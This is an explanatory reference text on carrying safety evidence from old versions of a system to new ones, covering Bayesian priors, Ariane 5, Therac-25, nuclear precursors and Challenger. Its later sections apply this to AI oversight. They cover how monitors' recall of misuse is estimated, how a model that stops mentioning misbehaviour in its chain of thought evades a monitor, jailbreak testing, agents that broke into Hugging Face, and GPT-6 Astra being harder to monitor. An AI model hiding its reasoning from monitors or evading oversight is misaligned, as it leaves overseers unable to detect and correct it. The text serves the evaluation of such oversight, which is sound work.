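Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old version's PFD distribution as the prior for a new version is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. This prior looks cautious because it gives no credit for any improvement.

In one of their examples, belief about the old PFD follows a curve with a mean of 0.001, and c = 1. Ordinary Bayesian updating of that curve and the worst case compare as follows:

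| Failure-free demands on the new system | Expected PFD, old curve as prior | Worst-case expected PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.00014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.000026 |

After 100,000 demands, the figure that seems cautious is about three times too low. If the old version was very unreliable, an improved version may still be mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass a test that a very unreliable one would fail. Using the old curve gives this possibility too little weight because it means assuming that bad versions are still as bad as they were, and testing would easily catch versions that bad.

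### When more old evidence lowers confidence

So far the assessor has had opinions about the old system but has not counted its successes. Salako and colleagues include both records, with n_A failure-free demands on the old system and n_B on the new one. As in the one-system method, the assessor has confidence θ that each system meets a demanding goal ε, and wants to know how likely the new one is to meet the target p_T. When c is larger than θ and θ is above one half, their worst-case prior has four parts:

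- With probability c + θ − 1, both PFDs equal ε.
- With probability c − θ, both systems just miss the target.
- With probability 1 − c, the old system is practically perfect and the new one just misses the target.
- With probability 1 − c, the old system always fails and the new one has a PFD of ε.

A single success on the old system rules out the last case. If the best conceivable PFD is zero and n = n_A + n_B, the lowest possible confidence is

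(c + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ / [(c + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ + (c − θ)(1 − p_T)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p_T)^(n_B)]

One example is a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. The target is at most one fatal event in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. With θ = 0.9 and no record from the first city, the company needs 75.5 million failure-free miles in the second city for 95% confidence. If c = 0.95, the most helpful record from the first city is about 460 million miles long, which reduces the requirement to about 17 million miles according to the formula.

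A longer record from the first city helps less, and beyond about 6.4 billion miles the company would need more miles in the second city than if it had no earlier record. This is because, under the worst-case prior, a very long failure-free record makes it increasingly likely that the car is practically perfect in the first city, and the prior links perfection there with narrowly missing the safety target in the second.

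Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to that link, because experience rarely supports it. But the assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude it. They advise looking for further evidence that would exclude it, or for a mistake in how the assessor translated the evidence into probabilities. They warn against choosing whichever form of belief gives the best result.

### From winter to summer

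Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this approach to an autonomous vehicle that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. The software and roads stay the same, but the mix of rain, darkness, glare and traffic changes. They count scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and call the chance of failure per scenario X_A in winter and X_B in summer.

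The assessor in their example has three beliefs:

- With probability 0.8, X_A is at most 10⁻⁴.
- With probability 0.8, X_B is at most 10⁻⁴.
- With probability 0.9, X_B is no higher than X_A.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report how confident one can be that X_B is at most 10⁻³ after 200 failure-free summer scenarios. The confidence is 0.844 without any winter record and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, and direct summer evidence raises confidence faster.

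They base the 0.9 on the share of adverse scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer, but don't calculate it from those figures. In the sum above, fewer adverse scenarios reduce the overall failure rate only if the failure rate for each type of scenario stays the same. Suppose the vehicle fails in 5 of 10,000 adverse scenarios and 1 of 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate then falls from about 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ in winter to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ in summer. But if 1% of the summer scenarios classed as ordinary involve groups of cyclists in low sun, and the vehicle fails in 1 in 100 of these, the summer rate rises to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave a better link between the scenario statistics and this belief to future work.

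### Checking the vehicle figures

The 0.899 should be a lower limit, meaning that no prior consistent with the three beliefs gives less confidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof and refer to earlier papers for a similar one. The check below is this reference's own calculation. It uses a prior that meets all three printed constraints:

| Probability | X_A (winter) | X_B (summer) |
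|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 0 | just above 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | just above 10⁻³ | slightly lower, but still above 10⁻³ |

The first and third rows add up to the 0.8 for winter, and the first two add up to the 0.8 for summer. Every row except the third satisfies "no worse". After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the four rows have weights of 0.621, 0, 0.082 and 0.030, which total 0.733. Only the first two rows support the claim, so the confidence is 0.621/0.733, or about 0.847.

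A single valid prior that gives a value below 0.899 is enough to show that 0.899 is not a lower limit under the printed constraints. The formula from Salako and colleagues, which they say is proved, also gives 0.847. The starting figure of 0.844 seems too high as well, since the one-system method gives 0.827 for 200 summer scenarios alone. A constraint missing from the paper or an error in the calculation might explain the difference. Until the proof is available, 0.899 is only a reported figure. Under the older formula, an assessor with the same winter record would need about 725 summer scenarios to reach 0.899, instead of 200.

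The same formula shows how the winter record's value changes with its length. A negative number in the last column means the assessor needs that many extra summer scenarios to offset the winter record.

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Lowest confidence with 200 summer scenarios | Summer scenarios replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.807 | −150 |
| 500 | 0.832 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 | 160 |
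| 2,200 | 0.858 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 0.835 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 | −490 |

The reported exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios is therefore more reliable than the reported confidence. A thousand winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones here, compared with 120 in the paper. But the benefit peaks at about 2,200 winter scenarios, beyond the range that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plotted, and then declines instead of levelling off. A single winter success also lowers confidence, because it rules out the case where the vehicle always fails in winter but is good in summer.

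One successful winter drive is not a reason to think a vehicle is more dangerous in summer. These reversals are a sign that the three beliefs leave out something the assessor knows, for example that a vehicle which always fails in winter is unlikely to be excellent in summer. An assessor who can justify such a belief should state it and recalculate.

### Ariane 5: the same software on a faster rocket

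The worst-case prior for the self-driving car combined perfect past performance with inadequate future performance. That combination occurred with the European rocket Ariane 5. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, then broke up and exploded.

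Ariane 5's inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. One function aligned the system before launch. It kept running briefly after lift-off, which Ariane 4 had needed but Ariane 5 did not. The function converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The programmers had protected some conversions against values that were too large, but not this one, because Ariane 4's trajectory kept the value well within the limit.

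Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. The resulting value exceeded the software's limit, and the inertial reference computer treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, reports that both inertial reference systems failed simultaneously. This was a common cause failure, because the backup ran the same software on the same data. The main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to an extreme position.

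Ariane 5 did not meet the condition of "no worse operating conditions". Littlewood and colleagues cite it as a case where engineers wrongly believed that the new environment was no more demanding than the old one. Ariane 4 never reached such high horizontal speeds, so they had a share of zero in its sum of demand types. Even though the software hadn't changed, any number of successful Ariane 4 flights would have given no evidence about its chance of failure at those speeds.

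A ground test with Ariane 5's planned trajectory could have revealed the fault before launch. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* calls for a complete system test with realistic input data and as much real equipment as possible. The Board also wanted the alignment function switched off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, no software running in flight unless the flight needs it.

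### Therac-25: the same software without its safety net

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused software from earlier models. One of those models, the Therac-20, had independent hardware interlocks that kept the beam off if the machine was in an unsafe state. The Therac-25 relied more on software for this protection.

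In a 1983 safety analysis, the company left software errors out of its calculation, assuming that extensive testing on a simulator and experience in the field had reduced them. The software engineers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who later investigated the accidents, described one of the remaining errors. If an operator entered the wrong type of treatment and corrected it within about eight seconds, the machine could miss the correction and deliver a high-intensity beam while its parts were in the wrong position.

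This case broke the "same system" condition. The earlier machines' record was evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but the company used it as evidence for the software alone. Suppose the software creates a dangerous state in one treatment out of 10,000 and the interlocks miss one such state in 1,000. Together they injure a patient once in ten million treatments, so 100,000 treatments would almost certainly pass without an injury, although the software would have failed about ten times. Without the interlocks, the accident rate is a thousand times higher. The argument for adding a safety monitor applies here in reverse, since removing one can only add to the demands on which the system fails.

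The record was also incomplete, because it counted injuries but not the times the hardware had prevented them. At Salem, an operator's quick response had similarly kept a broken trip device from being noticed. After the Therac-25 accidents became known, a physicist in Chicago found the same software error in a Therac-20. That machine's fuses had tended to blow when new students entered unusual sequences of commands. Each blown fuse was evidence of faulty software and would have protected any patient being treated, but until then it had looked like a nuisance.

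## What do recorded incidents leave out?

An incident that a monitor misses enters the record only if something else finds it. Suppose a company's monitor flagged 40 attempts to misuse an AI system last year. It caught 95% of attempts if there were 42, but only 10% if there were 400. The monitor's count is 40 in both cases, so it cannot show what share of attempts the monitor caught.

Changes in the count over time are just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 40 to 20 the next year, misuse may have halved, or people may have learnt to word their requests so that the monitor doesn't flag them. The count could also fall because an update made the monitor worse at detecting misuse.

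### Which evidence is independent of the monitor?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough for its most capable models. The possible evidence it lists includes the prevalence of jailbreaks "identified via monitoring and reports" in past deployments. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it would normally refuse.

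OpenAI lists this as evidence that the model resists jailbreaks. The monitoring data can support that claim only if we already know the monitor's recall, the share of jailbreaks it catches, because the count would be low whether the model resisted every jailbreak or the monitor missed them all.

The reports are more independent because a user or outside researcher can discover a jailbreak and tell the company without the monitor's help. But somebody who wants to build a weapon has reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak that works, so the reports come mostly from well-meaning people. A report by the company's own staff is independent only if they weren't following up an alert. OpenAI also mentions manual inspection of past deployments as evidence that a model behaves as intended. Such an inspection is independent if the inspectors choose what to read without looking at the monitor's flags.

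Besides counting incidents, the framework suggests attacking each monitor deliberately to measure its recall and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI calls all of these examples illustrative. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026. The 2025 version says that OpenAI sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but it gives no figure for recall. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should commit to measurable thresholds for how well their safeguards work. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against established risk management practice, and the median score was 18%.

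### Estimating recall from a second route

Incidents that somebody found without the monitor can serve as a test of it. Suppose that the monitor flags 40 real incidents, staff find 20 by another route, and 12 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 20 incidents that staff found, so its estimated recall is 12/20, or 60%. If it caught 60% of all incidents and that came to 40, the total is

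40/0.6 = (40 × 20)/12 ≈ 67

The two lists together contain 48 different incidents, which leaves about 19 that neither route found.

This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they might catch 40 fish, mark them, put them back and later catch 20. If 12 of those have marks, the lake probably holds about 67 fish.

The estimate is rough because it depends on only 20 incidents. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 36% to 81%, so the total could be from about 50 to 110. Small mistakes in the lists also matter. If staff found 6 of their 20 incidents by following up the monitor's alerts, those 6 can't be used to estimate recall. That leaves 14 independent incidents, of which the monitor caught 6. Its estimated recall falls to 43% and the estimated total rises to 93.

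Both lists may also leave out whole areas of use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models in most deployment settings. If a monitor catches 60% of incidents where it runs, but a fifth of all incidents happen where it doesn't, its overall recall is 48%.

### When both routes find the easy cases

The calculation assumes that the two routes are independent, meaning that staff are no more likely to learn of an incident the monitor caught than one it missed. This is often false, because both a classifier and a human can easily spot a clumsy attempt at misuse but miss a careful one.

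In the next example, half of 200 incidents are easy to find and half are hard. Within each group, the two routes are independent.

| | Easy | Hard | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Found by staff | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| On both lists | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Estimated recall | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 135 |

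The monitor's true recall is 50%, but the combined lists suggest 74%, because four fifths of the incidents that staff found were easy ones. In general, let r be the chance that the monitor catches a given incident and s the chance that staff find it. On average, the estimate is then approximately

true recall + cov(r, s)/mean(s)

The covariance, cov(r, s), is positive when the same incidents are easy for both routes. Here it is 0.06 and the mean of s is 0.25, and dividing the first by the second gives the extra 24 percentage points.

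Estimating the easy and hard incidents separately gives the correct total of 200. But the estimate for the hard group depends on a single incident that appears on both lists. If two had appeared on both by chance, the estimate would have been 50 instead of 100, and if none had, there would have been no estimate. Incidents that neither route can detect are a bigger problem, because adding a thousand of them would not change any estimate in the table.

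Recorded incidents can also make a monitor's recall look too low. This happens if staff search mainly where they know the monitor is weak, because they will find many incidents that it missed. It also happens if they fail to notice that two entries describe the same incident.

### Software reviewers and disease registers

In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T applied capture–recapture to software inspection. Several reviewers looked for faults in a design document before anyone wrote the code, and the researchers used the overlap between their lists to estimate how many faults remained. If the estimate was high, the document needed another inspection.

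Lionel Briand and colleagues compared several versions of the method in 2000. They found that it can seriously underestimate the number of faults when there are too few reviewers, and they recommended a version that accounts for some faults being harder to find than others. An underestimate is particularly harmful here because it can lead a team to stop looking too soon.

Public health researchers have used the method for longer. In 1949 C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming compared the official register of births and deaths in an area near Calcutta with a house-to-house survey to find out how many the register had missed. They also proposed splitting the records into groups of similar cases, as in the table above. Epidemiologists later compared doctors' notifications of tuberculosis with laboratory results and hospital records. Those lists are not fully independent, since a positive laboratory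 result may prompt a doctor to notify the case.

A third list helps because it can show that two of the lists overlap more than they would by chance. But patients who never see a doctor are missing from all three, so comparing the lists can't reveal them. Similarly, a developer who compares alerts, user reports and staff audits will miss misuse that looks harmless in all three.

### Five out of five

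Sometimes a company knows of only a few independently found incidents, and its monitor caught them all. Recall is one minus the PFD, so the zero-failure bound for service records also shows how little this proves. At 95% confidence, the result supports only a recall above these values:

| Incidents, all caught | Recall above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

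Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring raised an alert on a replay of recorded activity from agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Taken alone, this test on a single incident supports only a recall above 5%. Even that is generous, because OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in response to the same incident. An incident is a fair test of a monitor only if the developers did not use that incident to improve the monitor.

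A company that wants more independent incidents can have staff read a random sample of the interactions its monitor did not flag. Because the sample is random, it does not depend on how easy the incidents are to find, as long as the readers recognise them. But incidents are rare. If staff read 30,000 out of a million unflagged interactions and find nothing, the zero-failure bound still allows one missed incident in 10,000, or about 100 in the whole million. If the monitor had flagged 40 incidents, its recall could be as low as 29%.

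### From an event to a probability of core damage

Serious nuclear power accidents are so rare that a record of them alone would contain almost nothing. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme therefore also analyses events that did not damage a reactor core. A review group recommended more analysis of this kind in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

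According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor first screens the event reports that plants must file. Analysts then adjust a computer model of the plant's safety systems to match what went wrong and calculate how likely core damage was. They also consider whether the crew could have repaired or bypassed the failed equipment.

A simplified plant shows how this works. It loses outside power about once in 25 years and has two emergency diesel generators, each with a 3% chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 2% chance that nobody restores power before core damage begins. Leaving out common causes, the conditional core damage probability after a loss of power is

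0.03 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵

If the plant loses power while one diesel is broken, the figure rises to 0.03 × 0.02, or 6 × 10⁻⁴. Even if the other diesel started in the actual event, the calculation gives it a 3% chance of failing, because the aim is to estimate how often such an event would end badly.

Now suppose instead that the plant never lost power, but staff discover that one diesel had been broken for 90 days. The analysts then calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage over that period:

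0.04 × (90/365) × (6 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.8 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁶

The NRC calls such a condition a precursor if the increase is at least 10⁻⁶. It classes a precursor as important if the increase is at least 10⁻⁴, and as significant if it is at least 10⁻³. For events such as a reactor trip, the threshold can be higher, depending on the plant. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana led to a reactor trip with a conditional probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC did not count it as a precursor because that plant's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

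### Are the probabilities believable?

The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check. It includes 45 entries from 1974 to 2002, among them the Salem breaker failures at 5 × 10⁻³. Their probabilities of core damage add up to about 1.0, so about one of them would be expected to damage a core. None did, and the chance of that was roughly 30% if the probabilities are right. The list leaves out Three Mile Island, where the core was damaged.

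This is compatible with the NRC's figures but doesn't confirm them, because two events account for 0.7 of the total. One is the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The other is a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where the steam generators boiled dry while faulty instruments showed that they had enough water.

A precursor's score also depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate it. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC scored this event at 10⁻³, just high enough for the list of significant precursors. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. An analyst who ranked the 1970s events by score would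 have put Davis-Besse near the bottom. The description of the event was more useful than its score because it showed how the next accident could begin.

### What the precursor record misses

Plants usually don't have to file an event report when one of several redundant trains fails, so event reports can miss overlapping failures. In one of the NRC's examples, a reactor trips and an emergency cooling pump isn't needed. Twenty days later the pump fails a test, and the plant works out that it would also have failed on the day of the trip. An analyst who sees only the report on the trip will underestimate the risk. Analysts therefore check other reports from the same plant, up to a year back, for overlapping failures. They partly make up for missing reports with inspection reports and conversations with NRC staff who know the plant.

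NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors, nine of which came from plants' event reports. Plants filed 165 reports that year. The first screening removed 141, and analysts found the nine precursors among the other 24. The tenth, the failure of a diesel generator during a 24-hour test at Waterford, had no event report and entered the record through a preliminary inspection finding. This one-in-ten share can't be used to estimate how many precursors the reports miss, because inspectors also look into the events that plants report.

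The number of precursors is a poor guide to the risk they carried. The NRC identified 74 from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total calculated risk. A record could include the other 72 and still omit most of that risk.

### How people read near misses

Even a complete record helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events where chance helped to avert failure. In their first experiment, students, NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or came close to failing and was saved by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly lower after a failure.

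The second set of experiments tested what people do after a near miss. Participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when a dust storm threatened to damage it. Everyone received the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose to drive on more often.

Some of this could be sensible learning. Suppose somebody thinks a storm disables the rover 40% of the time, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it came from ten earlier storms. After three storms without damage, the estimate should fall to 4/13, or about 31%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but they found that people with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The experiments used imaginary missions, so they are better evidence that this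 effect exists than of how large it is in a control room.

The effect also depends on how people see a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. People are more likely to see it as a disaster that almost happened if a tree falls where their car was parked an hour earlier than if a storm passes without damage.

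*Interpreting Near Misses*, a column from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, says that most people find near misses reassuring and that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings. If so, it is unwise to rely on people to notice the danger themselves, and an incident report should describe what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

### The shuttle's O-rings

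The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The rings were supposed to keep hot gas in without being damaged. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. Rings were damaged on later flights too, but each shuttle returned safely. On 28 January 1986 a joint on Challenger leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

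Managers had come to treat erosion of the rings as acceptable. One of their arguments was that the erosion on one flight was a third of the ring's radius deep, while a ring in an experiment had failed only once it was cut a full radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected this because the design did not allow for any erosion. The damage showed that engineers didn't understand the joint, and nobody could say how deep the erosion would go next time.

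The safe returns were also weak evidence because there were so few of them. Before the Challenger disaster, seven flights had returned safely despite damage to the O-rings between booster segments. That record is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 35% of losing the shuttle each time such damage occurs. Even this bound assumes that the next launch resembles the earlier ones, and Challenger's final launch took place in much colder weather.

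The evening before the launch, engineers from the boosters' manufacturer warned that cold could stop the rings from sealing. The discussion compared the temperatures of the flights with damage. These ranged from 12 to 24 °C and showed no obvious pattern. As the commission pointed out, the comparison left out the flights without damage:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | With O-ring damage |
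|---|---|---|
| 17 °C or below | 4 | 4 |
| 19 °C or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.4%. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data makes this evidence somewhat weaker. The relationship was not visible in a record of only incidents, because that record left out the undamaged flights that showed how much safer warm launches were.

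### When a near miss is good news

Some near misses are arguably evidence that a safety barrier works. If a pressure surge reaches a shutdown valve and the valve closes as designed, the valve has passed a test under real conditions. An engineer who treated every such event as a narrow escape would ignore good evidence and might replace a reliable valve.

This argument works when a barrier intended for the event stopped it, performed within its limits, and had some margin left. The O-rings don't meet these conditions because they were not meant to erode. Neither does an event that ended well because of the weather, or because an operator happened to be looking at the right screen. At Salem, the quick manual trip was good evidence about the operator, but it was needed because the breakers had failed to open automatically.

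Even when the barrier works perfectly, the event also shows that a demand occurred, which may be news. Suppose that engineers expect one demand in ten years, a guess they hold only loosely, and give the barrier a 10% chance of failing on it. The estimated accident rate is one in 100 years. A demand then arrives in the first year and the barrier holds. In a standard Bayesian calculation that gives the guess about the demand rate the weight of one demand in ten years, and the guess about the barrier the weight of one failure in ten demands, the estimates change as follows:

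| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Chance that the barrier fails | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| Accidents per year | 0.010 | 0.017 |

The barrier now looks slightly better, but the plant looks about 65% more dangerous. If such demands had come four times a year for decades, one more would barely change the estimated demand rate, and the barrier's success would be mildly reassuring.

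## Can safety evidence carry over from one AI model to the next?

AI companies change their systems far more often than chemical plants do. A company may replace a monitor, or it may replace only the AI model the monitor watches. Both changes can invalidate earlier test results, but for different reasons.

The company can check a new monitor fairly easily by running it on stored transcripts of what its model did, including cases that the old monitor caught or missed. Since the transcripts stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the monitor.

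Replacing the watched model looks less serious because nobody has touched the monitor. But the stored transcripts show how the old model acted and wrote, and the monitor now has to read a different one. Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour that a model mentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. It catches only 40% of misbehaviour that the model doesn't mention. If the old model mentioned 90% of its misbehaviour, the monitor's recall was

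0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

If the new model mentions only half of its misbehavior, the same monitor misses 32.5% of cases instead of 10.5%. Even if the new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, the monitor misses about 55% more cases in total. The monitor is unchanged but has to work under different conditions, as the Ariane 4 software did on Ariane 5.

### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

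The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The chairs who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

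Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, let a provider do less work on a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares the new model with a safe reference model, separately for each kind of risk. A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
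- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than those of the reference model. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
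- No known difference between the models could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen.

If the new model qualifies, the provider doesn't have to get independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. The provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. The provider still has to assess the risks itself before release and justify the comparison in its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

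A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because it usually scores higher than its predecessor. The rule is more useful for smaller models. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains three models of one family, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and releases them together. The developer would demonstrate safety for Opus and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet.

Some of these conditions are lenient. A model on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had a full assessment under the Code. The American 510(k) procedure for medical devices has a similar weakness. The Code also doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped part of the assessment can become the reference for the next one. If it can, several small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no single comparison would show.

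### What triggers a new assessment?

Under the Code, a provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the original argument for safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give examples: further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a material change in how people use the model. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model also counts as grounds for an update. Evidence of a problem therefore carries over more easily than evidence of safety, much as the NRC needs less evidence to treat equipment as failed than as working.

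If a provider deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Reports must also cover developments that affect how well safeguards work, and one of the Code's examples is a chain of thought that has become harder for humans to read. A provider could therefore have to report a loss of legibility even if the model had gained no dangerous ability.

Developers have their own frameworks too, and the early versions used numerical triggers for testing. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms. In 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six months. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests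 after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further fine-tuning.

OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the twofold compute trigger and covered every frontier model the company planned to release, as well as any deployment change that meant earlier reports no longer reasonably applied. This fits the purpose better, since twice the compute doesn't mean twice the risk. But outsiders can check a number more easily than a company's judgement that an old report still applies.

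Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in developers' frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, which the EU Code requires, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weaker promise. California's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A vague trigger probably makes a violation harder to prove.

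They also argue that companies should keep checking their safeguards even if a model's abilities stay the same, because outside tools and methods of attack improve. Checks triggered only by changes to the model would miss these improvements.

### What OpenAI carried over to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The safety document for the release, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compares the model mainly with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and shows how a developer combines old evidence with new tests.

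To assess Astra's biological risk, OpenAI relied partly on earlier laboratory studies of how much AI helps people with practical work, rather than waiting for a new one. It also ran four written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and Astra exceeded the warning level in three. OpenAI therefore treats the model as highly capable in biology and applies the safeguards this requires. Using old evidence to conclude that a model is highly capable is fairly safe, because a mistake would lead to unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI was more careful with the claim that Astra falls short of the next and highest level, Critical, and based it on four tests of biological design, three of them new.

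OpenAI also reused old attacks. It checked that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, and its fixed test set consists of prompts that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. A good result shows that OpenAI has fixed known weaknesses but is less informative about new ones. To address this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used for training. It also ran new automated attacks that adapt to Astra's answers.

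Third, OpenAI carried over a safeguard, basing its monitoring of customers' Astra agents on the system it uses for its own staff. Customers ask for different things than OpenAI engineers do, so the system's internal record can't establish the monitor's recall outside the company. OpenAI did test parts of the internal system on Astra, and the results are described below.

According to the system card, scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because test questions, grading models and policies change. In the new card, OpenAI reports comparison values for the older models, sometimes from later versions of those models.

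### One monitor reads two models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card contains the measurements. In the main comparison, both models worked on the same kinds of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both. OpenAI varied whether the monitor could read only the chain of thought, only the actions and answers, or everything.

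The score combines the monitor's recall with the share of innocent cases it correctly cleared. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally scored lower on Astra when it could read everything. It scored higher on Astra when it could read only the actions, but this isn't entirely good news, because in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures and Astra's leak was easier to spot because Astra hid them less skilfully.

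Using the same monitor for both models isolates the effect of changing the watched model, but it may favour Sol, whose own reasoning style the monitor shares. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested both models. It did not measure whether Astra evades monitors, but it found a large increase in abilities that could help it do so. The table combines results from OpenAI and AISI:

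| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
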